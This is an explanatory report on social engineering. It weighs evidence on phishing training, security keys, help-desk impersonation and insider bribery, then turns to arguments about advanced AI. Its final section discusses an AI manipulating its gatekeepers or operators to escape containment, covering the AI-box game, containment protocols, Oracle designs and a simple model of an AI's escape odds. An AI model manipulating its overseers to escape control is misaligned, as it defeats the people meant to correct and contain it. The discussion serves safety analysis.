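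The largest effect in the 2021 trial also came from a prompt. Some employees saw a short warning above each simulated email saying it looked suspicious. They clicked 1,427 times, while a group of about the same size without warnings clicked 3,964 times. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did not reduce clicks significantly more. This fits Levine's theory that people need a trigger before they consider deception, since the warning appears before they decide and the teaching page appears afterwards. But the company put these warnings only on simulated emails, so some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. The effect would probably be smaller if the warnings also appeared on genuine messages.

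### Only people who click get trained

Most organisations have no control group, so they try to judge whether the training works from records of who clicked on which email. This is difficult because only people who click see the teaching page, so the trained employees were more likely to click in the first place.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 responses to simulated phishing emails, sent to 19,341 staff at a US university in 17 rounds between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not. That gap could mean that clicking and seeing the page that followed made people more likely to click again, or just that some people always click more than others.

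They made two adjustments. One deals with the way a person's record affects whether they click and therefore whether they get trained. Each response gets a weight:

weight = probability of the response given the person's job and similar facts ÷ probability given those facts and their earlier clicks and reports.

If 12 per cent of people in a certain job click on an email, a click by someone whose record suggests a 40 per cent chance of clicking gets a weight of 12/40, or 0.3. A click by someone with a 4 per cent chance gets a weight of 3. Each person's weights are multiplied together across emails. In the weighted data, those who clicked have similar records to those who didn't, so comparing the two groups is fairer.

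The other adjustment accounts for lasting differences between people by adding facts about each person to the model, such as whether they clicked on the first email they received. These facts stand in for a general tendency to click.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Effect of a click and its teaching page on the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 points higher |
| Earlier record | 9.8 points higher |
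| Lasting differences | 1.4 points higher |
| Both | 7.1 points higher |

Oddly, adjusting for both gives a much larger effect than adjusting for lasting differences alone. Hydari and colleagues explain that their combined model only approximates those differences, so some of them may still inflate the result. They treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the lower and upper limits of the effect. If the lower figure is right, 85 to 90 per cent of the apparent tendency to repeat a mistake comes from lasting differences between people rather than from the last email.

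A common statistical method gives the opposite answer. It compares each response with the same person's average, and in these data it makes a click appear to reduce the chance of another by 8.8 percentage points. This known error, Nickell bias, arises when each person's record is short. A click raises the person's average, so their other responses look low by comparison. An organisation that used this method would wrongly conclude that its training was working well.

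The better estimates suggest that clicking and then seeing the teaching page didn't make people safer. They don't show that the page itself did harm, because everyone who clicked saw a page, so the data can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten seconds. Hydari and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn from a friendly page with no penalty that clicking is safe.

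The design of the page seemed to matter too. With a plain page, clicking once raised the chance of clicking again by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was only 1.3 points when the page dealt with the emotions or mental shortcuts that the lure had exploited, and it almost disappeared when the page also urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email did slightly worse than pages that didn't, even though most people would expect a phishing lesson to point them out.

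These results are worth testing but are weak evidence for any particular design. The university did not assign pages at random; each of the 17 lures came with its own page. The pages about emotions appeared only with lures that appealed to curiosity, and people who fell for those lures were less likely to click again anyway.

### The case for training

The best argument for training is that most organisations do it badly. Ho and colleagues studied an interactive lesson that made people answer questions about an example email. People who completed one were 19 per cent less likely to fail later tests than people who started one and gave up. Conscientious people may simply be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues reply that if conscientiousness were the whole explanation, people who finished the non-interactive lesson should have done better too, and they didn't. That is a fair point, but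 finishing the interactive lesson meant answering every question, while finishing the other only meant reaching a button at the bottom of the page, so the interactive lesson may have picked out more careful people. When the researchers compared whole groups, including everyone who gave up, no type of lesson was consistently best.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested interactive training that staff had to complete. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company to recorded lectures, lectures with interactive exercises, or no training until after the test. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 10.6 per cent after lectures, 10.4 per cent after lectures with exercises and 9.8 per cent without training, and the differences were not statistically significant.

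Only 462 people were in the untrained group, because the company needed nearly everyone to complete the training on time. The true untrained click rate could therefore plausibly have been between about 7 and 12.5 per cent, so the trial could easily have missed a gain like the hospital's. There was some sign that training helped against the most convincing lures, but perhaps 170 untrained people received one. Such results can also be unstable. In an earlier poster on the trial, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis reported from about 4,000 employees that interactive training increased reporting by 37 per cent. In the full results, the increase was much smaller and no longer significant.

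The most favourable recent result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which covered about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with the same owner. After each failure, employees had to complete a short lesson before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 per cent in January 2024 to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last three months of the year.

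The study had no untrained group, and other things changed during the year. The lowest rate, 2.8 per cent, came in August, when many employees were on holiday. Success rates for the 31 lures ranged from zero to 36 per cent, and some of the weaker ones, such as a Black Friday offer and a holiday gift, presumably went out near the end of the year. The fall could therefore reflect better-trained staff, weaker lures or both.

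Tóth and colleagues also credit the training for the finding that about 70 per cent of people who failed once did not fail again. But in the 2021 trial by Lain and colleagues, 69 per cent of the people who clicked also clicked only once, even though half of the staff saw no teaching page and the half who saw one did worse. When people fail about one email in twenty, most of those who fail once will not fail again within a year, with or without training.

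Other kinds of training may do better. Hydari and colleagues say that mindfulness training, which Jensen and others evaluated in 2017, can improve behaviour, but that the effects may fade and may not carry over to different lures. Training attention would at least suit the employees who blamed inattention rather than ignorance. Bullée's warnings to university staff had a larger effect than most embedded training, perhaps because staff received them recently and before making a mistake.

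| Study | Untrained control group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | Half of 14,733 | More failures with training |
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | 510 of 4,554 | Fewer repeat failures, but no better than a warning email |
| Ho and colleagues | About a fifth of 19,789 | Failure rate 1.7 points lower |
| Rozema and Davis | 462 of 12,511 | No significant difference |
| Hydari and colleagues | None, but statistical adjustment | Another click 1.4 to 7.1 points more likely |
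| Tóth and colleagues | None | Failures halved |

The only large improvement comes from a study that had no control group and did not adjust for who received the training. In one of the two largest trials with good control groups, training helped slightly, and in the other it hurt slightly. A well-run programme probably helps a little, but Ho and colleagues reasonably conclude that organisations would get more for their money from technical protection.

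### Many targets and many witnesses

A small benefit matters even less when an attacker can try many people and needs only one to fail. If n people each fail independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the effect if training cuts each person's failure rate from 10 to 8.3 per cent, the average gain at the hospital group.

| People who receive the email | At least one fails, untrained | At least one fails, trained |
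|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 82% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

With 20 recipients, training reduces the attacker's chance of success only from 88 to 82 per cent. Getting it below 10 per cent would require each person to fail only about 0.5 per cent of the time, and even the weakest lure at the hospital group fooled nearly 2 per cent. Training still reduces the number of people who fail, which saves some cleanup work. These figures assume that people fail independently, which probably exaggerates the risk, since colleagues warn one another and security staff can delete an email once they know about it.

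Sending an email to more people also makes it more likely that someone will report it. In the 2021 trial, the company gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they used it on just over 9 per cent of the simulated ones. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 recipients reports an email is 86 per cent, almost as high as the chance that at least one fails. About a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and between 30 and 40 per cent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, probably including one in the first five minutes. They had to estimate this because they never sent the same email to everyone at once.

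Staff kept reporting at a steady rate for all 15 months, and 68 per cent of their reports were correct. Software sorted most of the reports, so the security team had to examine only one or two reports a day from the 21,000 employees who had the reporting button. In the last five months, staff reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns, which comprised 28,830 emails. Rewards don't seem necessary, since the promise of a box of chocolates made no difference to reporting in the 2024 experiment.

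A report is most useful if it arrives before anyone clicks. Rozema and Davis examined 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports, and nine were reported before anyone clicked. Defenders would often have had only about half an hour to act, so the response would need to be largely automatic. Reporting also does little against a spear-phishing email or pretext call that reaches only one person, and it did not stop the attackers who phoned Twitter's staff in 2020.

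## Which defences have worked?

An organisation that can't stop attackers from deceiving its staff can still limit what the attackers gain by it. Security professionals often call people the weakest link in security, but the poor results of training don't prove them right.

### The dispute over the "weakest link"

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, challenged the idea that people break security rules because they are careless. They collected 139 questionnaires about passwords and interviewed 30 people at a technology company and a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents admitted writing their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month.

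Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. Security departments think users are hopeless and tell them little, so users see no threat and work around any rule that gets in their way. The departments respond with stricter rules, which take more effort to follow and so give users more reason to avoid them. At the construction company in their study, where the threats were obvious, staff took very good care of their own passwords.

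The study relies on self-reports and is about passwords, but its argument extends easily to deception. If a company's IT staff regularly ask people for their passwords, an attacker who phones and claims to be from IT is making a normal request. *Transforming the “weakest link”* (Sasse, Weirich and Brostoff, 2001) concluded that blaming users does not make security more effective and that designers should deal with the causes of the behaviour. CS-AWARE-NEXT's *Users are not stupid* (2023) summarises the researcher Julie Haney's view that blaming users is still common throughout the profession.

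Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further and argued that people are usually right to ignore security advice. On his account, advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Security advice can take more of users' time than the attack it prevents. If an attack hits 1 per cent of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that wastes time overall, even if it works perfectly. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, put US phishing losses at about 33 cents per internet user per year. He calculated that if every user spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses, their time would be worth nearly $16 billion a year, more than 250 times the losses. He accepted that most of the advice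 does some good, but complained that the people giving it treated users' time as if it had no value.

Herley's argument is stronger for bank customers, whose banks usually refund them, than for employees. One mistake at work can cost $100 million, as it did at MGM, so an employer has good reason to want more caution than the average loss would justify. But the employee making the effort loses almost nothing personally when an attack succeeds, so his explanation of why people ignore advice probably applies at work too.

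Organisations ask people to make many decisions that a machine could make better, such as whether a login page is genuine. Other decisions have to stay with people. A finance clerk must decide whether an invoice is genuine, and a help desk must somehow let in an employee who has lost a phone.

### How a security key defeats a fake page

A phishing-resistant login will not work on a fake site even if the user is fooled. The best-known kind uses a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, describes the version they and others developed at Google. They assumed from the start that most users would fall for a good fake page and type in their passwords.

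Many companies ask for a six-digit code as well as a password, but a fake page can ask for both. The attacker types them into the real site within seconds, and the real site can't tell who typed them. A security key replaces the code with an exchange between machines:

1. When the user registers the key with the real site, the key generates a secret number and a matching public one. The site keeps the public number, and only that key can use the secret one.
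2. At each login, the site sends a random challenge. The browser passes it to the key, together with the address of the site the browser is actually connected to.
3. The key compares that address with the one from registration. If they match and the user touches the key, it uses the secret number to sign the challenge.
4. The site checks the signature with the public number. The signature answers only that challenge, so a copy of it is useless later.

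If an employee has given a password to a convincing fake page, the attacker can enter it at the real site, receive a challenge, and pass the challenge to the fake page for the employee's security key to sign. But the browser gives the key the fake page's address, and the key has no secret number for that address, so it rejects the request even if the employee fully believes the page is real and keeps touching the key. There is also no code for an attacker to ask for over the phone.

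Keys were also fairly cheap to run. Google gave more than 50,000 employees about two keys each, and a basic model cost around $20 in 2018. Lang and colleagues report that 3 per cent of logins failed with one-time codes and none failed with keys, and that the switch saved thousands of hours of support work a year. They were assessing their own design, but failed logins and support requests are easy to count.

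### Evidence from Google and Cloudflare

Google began requiring security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that it had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since then among more than 85,000 employees. Some takeovers may have gone unnoticed, and Google didn't say how many there had been before the requirement. Still, even the least convincing email at the Californian hospital group fooled nearly 2 per cent of staff, so it is striking that a workforce of Google's size went more than a year without a known takeover.

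Google's *New research* (2019) compared several login checks on ordinary users' accounts. The year-long study, with New York University and the University of California, San Diego, included groups that charged about $750 to break into a chosen person's account.

| Extra check at login | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Question such as the last login location | As low as 10% | Similarly weak |
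| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key only | Not reported | No successful phishing |

The users chose their own protection, and people who buy a security key are probably more careful than most. That could explain part of the gap between keys and text messages, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the way keys work should also make them more effective.

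Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, gives the most detailed account of an attack on employees who used security keys. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, with a link to a copy of the company's login page. The attackers had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier. Three employees entered their passwords. The attackers tried to log in with these passwords but failed, because every Cloudflare application also required a key.

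Three out of 76 is about 4 per cent, which is a good result by the standards of the training trials, but it would still have been enough for the attackers. For a 95 per cent chance that none of 76 people would fall for such a message, each would have to fail less than about once in 1,500 attempts, and no training programme has come close to that rate.

Twilio, a communications company, suffered a very similar attack at around the same time, and the attackers got in. This suggests that the keys protected Cloudflare, although the two companies may have differed in other ways, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the software it used to require the keys. The fake page was also set up to download a remote-control program after the login step. A key would not have stopped Cloudflare's employees from installing the program, but none of them got that far.

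Passkeys apply the same method using the user's phone or computer instead of a separate device. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began recommending them to the public over passwords wherever a service offers them. It had not done so a year earlier because of practical problems, according to the NCSC's *Leave passwords in the past*, which also cites Google data showing that just over half of Google's active UK users had registered a passkey. The NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* classes every older form of two-step login as phishable, including codes from an app and prompts on a phone. However, a registered passkey gives little protection if the site still accepts a password and a code instead.

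### Approvals, checks and delays

Organisations also have defences that depend on procedure rather than a device. For each one, the table lists the stage of an attack it interrupts and its main drawback.

| Defence | Stage it interrupts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second-channel check | The pretext, since the real person can disown it | A few minutes per request |
| Approval by two people | The request | A second person's time, and delay when one is away |
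| Narrow access rights | The request, which yields less | More requests for access and more exceptions |
| Waiting period | The exit | Delays for honest customers and staff |
| Reporting without blame | Contact with anyone not yet deceived | Staff to examine many false alarms |

There is much less evidence for second-channel checks than for keys. It comes largely from frauds that such a check would have stopped, such as the one against Arup, and few people write up frauds that were stopped by calling back. The reasoning is still sound, because the check doesn't depend on how convincing the attacker is. Heaton (2026), in *The call that comes from your own IT desk*, recommends it against a group that Google's analysts described in August 2026. The group had spent the year ringing employees on their personal phones about a supposedly compulsory security upgrade, and could make the real help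 desk's number appear on the screen. The displayed number therefore doesn't confirm who is calling, but an employee who hangs up and dials it will reach the real help desk.

The check works best as a rule for every request of a certain kind, so that it doesn't rely on staff noticing anything wrong.

Two-person approval works best when the approvers judge a request independently, but they rarely do. If a false request fools each approver 30 per cent of the time, and their judgements are independent, it fools both 9 per cent of the time. If the second person approves 90 per cent of whatever the first has approved, the figure rises to 27 per cent, so the second signature adds almost no protection. Mitnick's target at Motorola consulted a second person, who lent her own login to help. The second approver needs separate information, such as the original contract or a call to the supplier, and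 needs to know that refusing is acceptable.

Narrow access rights limit what any one deceived person can hand over. After the attacks on British retailers, the consultancy Crowe advised companies to restrict what outside IT support staff can reach. That advice makes sense, because the attackers of Marks and Spencer got in through a third party. But the restrictions may not match how people work. Employees at the technology company Adams and Sasse studied had individual passwords for work they did as a team, which they thought made no sense. One cheerfully admitted using colleagues' passwords so that any problem would be traced to those colleagues.

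A waiting period gives other defences time to work. The best example is the attack on XZ Utils, although the delay there wasn't planned as a defence. The main editions of Linux adopt new versions of a program slowly, and despite Jia Tan's lobbying, most hadn't yet adopted the backdoored version when Andres Freund found the backdoor. After Cloudflare was attacked, it decided to restrict access to any website whose address was less than 24 hours old. This would have blocked the fake login page on company devices, and it causes users little trouble because they seldom need a site on the day someone registers it. A day's delay on urgent payments would be much more disruptive.

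Cloudflare's account also shows most clearly what fast reporting can do. Employees began reporting the texts within about a minute. The security team blocked the fake site on company devices within three minutes and warned all staff within nine, but didn't finish resetting the three stolen passwords until 48 minutes after the first texts. Reporting probably reduced the number of people who fell for the message, but the keys kept the attackers out. Without them, the resets would almost certainly have come too late, because the fake page forwarded each password to the attackers immediately.

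The company did not reprimand the three employees, and it tells staff to report anything odd even though more than 90 per cent of reports turn out to be harmless. It is unclear from its account whether this leniency made people report faster. The policy still seems reasonable, because an employee who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet, and the person who has just typed a password into a fake page knows more about the attack than anyone else in the company. The email copied to managers in Lain and colleagues' Swiss trial did reduce clicking, so some embarrassment may help. An organisation that relies on it should check whether people also stop admitting their mistakes.

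### How attackers get round the login

As logins got stronger, attackers turned to the procedures around them. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), issued with foreign partners and updated in July 2025, describes how one criminal group does this. (CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.) Where employees approved logins through a prompt on their phone, the group sent prompts repeatedly until the employee pressed "Accept". Many apps now make the user type in a number from the login screen, which prevents absent-minded approval, but a caller posing as IT can read the number to the user.

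The group also persuaded mobile phone companies to move an employee's number to a SIM card it controlled. It then received any codes sent to that number, and would also receive the call if a help desk rang the employee back to confirm a request. Once inside a company, the attackers read its internal messages and often joined the calls on which staff discussed how to remove them. Confirming a request through a second channel therefore only helps if the attacker doesn't already control that channel, and during an intrusion the attacker may control the company's own chat system.

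Account recovery is the most serious weakness, because it can let an attacker get around even a security key. According to the FBI and CISA, the group often called a help desk several times. The attackers first learned what staff asked for before resetting a login, then used later calls to collect the answers for a particular employee. By the final call, they could pass the check and have the employee's login moved to their own device. Because the answers were correct, a help desk that followed its procedure would still have let them in.

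Account recovery is hard to tighten because honest people need it so often. In a Google experiment, 38 per cent of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked them to use it, and 34 per cent could not recall their second email address. Questions about personal details are easier for users, but Google found that they offer little protection against phishing because an attacker can trick the user into revealing the answers too. A spare key is a better solution because an employee who loses one key can log in with the other and does not have to convince anybody over the phone.

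Insiders can also sell access. Scattered Spider bought employees' and contractors' logins on criminal markets, though these may have been stolen rather than sold by their owners. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed a clearer case in May 2025. Criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' details, which they planned to use to impersonate the company. Nobody had deceived those staff, so neither a callback nor a security key would have helped. Companies can limit the damage by restricting what each person can access and recording what they view. Requiring a second person's approval also helps, unless the attacker can afford to bribe both people.

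National agencies have changed their advice in response. On 4 May 2025, days after the attacks on retailers, Ellison and Whitehouse advised companies in the NCSC's *Incidents impacting retailers* to review how their help desks confirm a caller's identity before a reset, especially for staff with wide access. Crowe suggests calling back on a known number or requiring several separate proofs of identity. In their July 2025 update, the FBI and CISA urge phishing-resistant login for every service where possible, starting with email, remote access and critical systems.

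Many organisations evidently still lack adequate defences against phone phishing. fromIT's *Fake IT calls are talking staff past MFA. Passkeys stop them*, published in November 2026, describes callers who send employees to a fake login page and then ask for the one-time code while still on the phone. Attackers did much the same to Twitter's staff in 2020. fromIT sells security services, but it is right that passkeys stop this particular attack.

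Other attackers avoid the login by stealing a session, the period after a login during which a site remembers the user, usually through a small file in the browser. Anyone who copies that file may be able to act as the user without logging in. Paganini (2026), in *IT Help Desk Impersonation Lets Hackers Bypass MFA*, reports that criminals posing as IT staff have been stealing Microsoft 365 sessions. Lang and colleagues recognised the risk of session theft in their original design. A key makes it harder to start a session fraudulently, but gives much less protection once the user has logged in and lets a supposed technician take over the computer.

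### When the person is the safeguard

Defences that still work after an attacker has deceived someone do better than those that rely on the person noticing. Training barely lowered the failure rate at the hospital group, while at Cloudflare, which used security keys, the people who were deceived did no harm. The evidence for keys, unlike that for training, doesn't come from randomised trials, so the exact difference is unknown.

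This lesson does not apply where a person's judgement is the safeguard. A security key shows that the right employee has logged in to the right site, but not whether the employee's next action is wise. The Arup employee would have passed any login check and still made the 15 transfers. Help-desk staff decide whether to grant a reset, and the operators of an AI system decide whether to widen its permissions. An organisation can make such decisions rarer and give people better records to check, but someone still has to decide, and an attacker can try to persuade that person.

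Security keys are less useful against long attacks, which often involve no false login. Lasse Collin, the maintainer of XZ Utils, deliberately gave Jia Tan access to the project after Jia Tan had done about a year of useful work on it. A security key on Jia Tan's account would not have stopped the backdoor, because it would only have confirmed that Jia Tan was the one logging in.

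## How has social engineering been used to reason about advanced AI?

Writers on AI risk asked whether a person's judgement could serve as a safeguard long before any AI system was capable enough to test the idea. They were responding to a common proposal to run a very capable AI on a computer with no outside connection and let it talk only to a few people, who would release it once they were sure it was safe. The weakness of this proposal is that the AI could influence those people by talking to them. The British mathematician I. J. Good warned decades ago that a superhuman machine might stop people from resetting it, partly by manipulating them. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He thought that, given years of their own time, the prisoners could surely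 come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free.

### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, turned this argument into a game. People had told him that no AI could talk them into releasing it once they had decided not to. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat against someone who believed this. The other player, the gatekeeper, could release the AI at any time. A gatekeeper who kept refusing for at least two hours would get $10, or $20 in the second game.

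Yudkowsky wrote down full rules after the second game:

- The AI player may say anything within the story, including lies, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character.
- If the gatekeeper runs a test on the AI within the story, the AI player decides how it turns out.
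- The release has to be deliberate. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Gatekeepers released Yudkowsky in three of five games. He won the first two, in March and July 2002. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) describes three more, against people who had offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first of these and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

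He kept the transcripts secret because he expected readers to say that the winning argument would not have worked on them. Research on compliance gives him some support. When Charles Hofling only described his telephone call to nurses and students, nearly all of them thought they would have refused. But the secrecy prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in.

Other people have played since, mostly users of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two games that Tuxedage won in 2013, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage also lost one game before these and two more soon afterwards, and wrote that gatekeepers should win by default. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage concluded on reflection that this had been a mistake. That regret would have been little use with a real AI, since the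 gatekeeper only has to agree for long enough to release it.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), a more recent player, Datawitch, describes being certain of winning but giving in after about four hours. The two players lived together, had no money at stake and had not announced the game in advance. Datawitch already believed that a superintelligent AI could talk its way out, and admitted that winning would not have changed that belief.

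### What the games can show

If the reports are honest, the games show that text alone can persuade someone who has firmly decided to refuse. Ordinary people played the AI and had only a few hours, so this would not have required superhuman ability or a long campaign. The result also fits cases in which people who were sure they would never give a stranger their office keys did so.

The games can't show how often this would happen, and Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He did not pick his gatekeepers at random. For the first two games he wanted people who said they could not imagine being persuaded, and the later gatekeepers struck him as merely curious. Even with random selection, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Uneventful games also tend to go unreported. Several readers of Datawitch's account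 mentioned that they had once played as gatekeeper and won easily, and one of them wondered how many similar results had never been published.

The low stakes are a more serious problem. A gatekeeper who gives in loses a few dollars and some pride, and knows throughout that there is no AI. Datawitch replies that the game is also easier for the gatekeeper than for a real guard, who would face a much more capable opponent and have to resist it through eight-hour shifts. Both points are fair, but nobody knows how large either effect is, so they may not cancel out.

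Without transcripts, we also can't rule out motives that would not exist with a real AI. Some gatekeepers cared about AI risk and might have liked the public to hear that an AI had got out. One reader of Tuxedage's post said he had read the log of the winning game and that it followed the rules, but his comment doesn't explain why the gatekeeper let the AI out. A reader of Datawitch's account suggested a sensible compromise in which a trusted outsider reads the log and answers a few set questions about it.

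The game also leaves out most of what social engineers do. The gatekeeper knows who is asking, what they want and that they may be lying, while the clerk who took Stanley Rifkin's call knew none of this. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI does not win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a gift that a real AI could use to escape, but most documented attacks worked in roughly that way, with the target granting something that seemed harmless. A person who resists open persuasion in the game could still fall for a routine request made under a false pretext.

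### The scholarly versions

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the idea of confining an AI in academic work in 2010. He considered keeping an AI in a simulated world that leaked no information, but pointed out that such a world would be useless, because even observing it lets information out and affects the observer. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2011) defined the problem as keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot communicate without permission. He proposed a protocol that he thought might delay harm from the AI while still letting people benefit from it, and he counted social engineering among the possible attacks.

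Yampolskiy's remedy was to limit what the AI can say. He ranked levels of communication from unrestricted conversation down to none, and favoured "safe questions", which people could in principle answer without the AI's help. A researcher with two possible cancer treatments might ask which to try first. The answer carries one bit of information, which leaves no room for flattery, threats or an invented emergency. Twenty such answers carry twenty bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages, while a 300-word reply in ordinary English carries more than a thousand bits.

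The restriction does leave room for bad advice. Yampolskiy argues that the researcher could have chosen either treatment anyway, so the AI only speeds things up. That is reasonable for one question but less so for hundreds, because an AI that consistently recommended the worse option could do a lot of damage without persuading anyone. The restriction also removes most of the reason for building the AI.

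In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a less restricted design, an AI that only answers questions, which they called an Oracle. Even if its isolation is technically perfect, an Oracle affects the world through its answers, and it could try to win more freedom by pretending to be benevolent, or by bribing or blackmailing the people who question it. The paper suggested checks such as asking it some questions whose answers are already known, and comparing the answers of several different AIs. These checks resemble the best advice on detecting lies, which is to ignore the speaker's manner and check what can be checked. They don't work for answers that nobody can verify, which are the ones people would most want from an Oracle.

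In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among six abilities, or "superpowers", that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. The others were improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and making money. According to Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), he thought an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, gain supporters and steer what people do. Grace adds that, by Bostrom's standard, an AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. An AI far below that standard could still deceive a company's staff, as the callers did at Twitter.

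*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the vocabulary of computer security more explicitly than earlier versions of the argument. It recommended identifying and withholding information that an AI could use for social engineering, and identifying the channels through which the AI's messages could reach untrained staff. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy regarded containment as a way to test an AI safely while researchers worked on making it trustworthy, and "not a long-term solution". They also wrote that Yudkowsky's experiment "found" that human factors make containment difficult, a stronger claim than he made for it.

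Most of this work assumed that developers would keep a powerful AI isolated until they trusted it. But companies gave their models internet access within months of launch, as Datawitch points out. The concern has therefore shifted from the person guarding an isolated AI to the many operators who work with an AI every day. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) applies the argument to AI company staff and concludes that a company should explicitly assess this risk before using a new model internally.

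### The argument in premises

These versions differ in their details but share a simple argument:

1. People can be manipulated into breaching security.
2. A capable AI with goals its developers did not intend would have reason to try.
3. It would be at least as good at this as human attackers.
4. Therefore, human refusal alone is not a reliable safeguard.

The security record strongly supports the claim that people can be manipulated. Competent staff at RSA, Twitter and Arup did what attackers wanted, and when a stranger asked university employees for their keys, most of those who hadn't been warned handed them over. Calling people the "weakest link" goes further than this evidence, since bad procedures caused many of the failures, but the argument about AI only requires that manipulation sometimes works.

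How much "sometimes" matters depends on how many attempts the AI gets. As with a phishing email sent to many people, a small chance of success each time becomes a large one over enough attempts. But this assumes that failed attempts cost the AI nothing, whereas a suspicious operator might report one and have the system shut down. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to a shutdown with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that success comes first is then

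p / (p + d).

If p is 1 per cent and d is 9 per cent, the AI has a one in ten chance of succeeding before it is stopped, however long it keeps trying. Employees in Lain and colleagues' 2021 trial reported about 9 per cent of simulated phishing emails, so the example's reporting rate is plausible. However, the example optimistically assumes that every report leads to a shutdown. It also assumes that an operator could recognise each attempt, whereas most of what Jia Tan did on XZ Utils was ordinary, useful work.

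The security record provides almost no evidence about whether an AI would have a reason to manipulate people. Criminals like Rifkin, who wanted money, clearly have motives. For AI, the usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, has more resources and can prevent people from changing the goal. Babcock and colleagues call the resulting tendencies "basic AI drives" and use them to predict what an unsafe AI would do. They allow that the theory could be false, but argue that it would still be useful as an upper bound on the difficulty, because few things could be more dangerous than an opponent with these drives.

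That is a sound way to design a container, but it isn't evidence that a particular AI will behave like this. A system could have an unintended goal and still find honest cooperation the best way to pursue it, especially if it would lose everything by being caught in a deception. Training might also make it unwilling to deceive its operators even when it would gain from doing so. Phishing cases can't show whether either is true of a given AI, so finding out requires studying what AI systems do.

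The record partly supports the claim about ability, because the standard set by human attackers is fairly low. Kevin Mitnick needed a telephone and a plausible story, and the attackers who phoned MGM's help desk reportedly needed about ten minutes. An AI would therefore not have to be a brilliant persuader to match them, but experiments on AI systems are needed to find out whether it does. The claim also rests on the unstated assumption that people are about as vulnerable to a request from an AI as to one from a supposed colleague, which the human cases cannot establish.

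This argument doesn't show that confinement is worthless or that an AI would eventually get whatever it wanted, though people sometimes use it that way. The same reasoning applies to banks, and they still operate. Since telephone fraud exposed the risk, they haven't relied on a single clerk to refuse fraudulent requests for large sums.

### Could an AI persuade far better than any person?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind an AI much better at persuasion than any human. Many people who accept the argument above doubt that such an ability is possible. Grace quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a general objection. Davis denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligent AI facing humanity to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant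 facing a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain but doesn't control what mice do.

More specifically, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in many persuasion tests risk little or nothing, since they only have to say that they have changed their minds. This is a strong objection to inferring from such tests that an AI could talk people into ruining themselves. It applies less to security, because a clerk who approves a bad request usually isn't giving up anything of their own.

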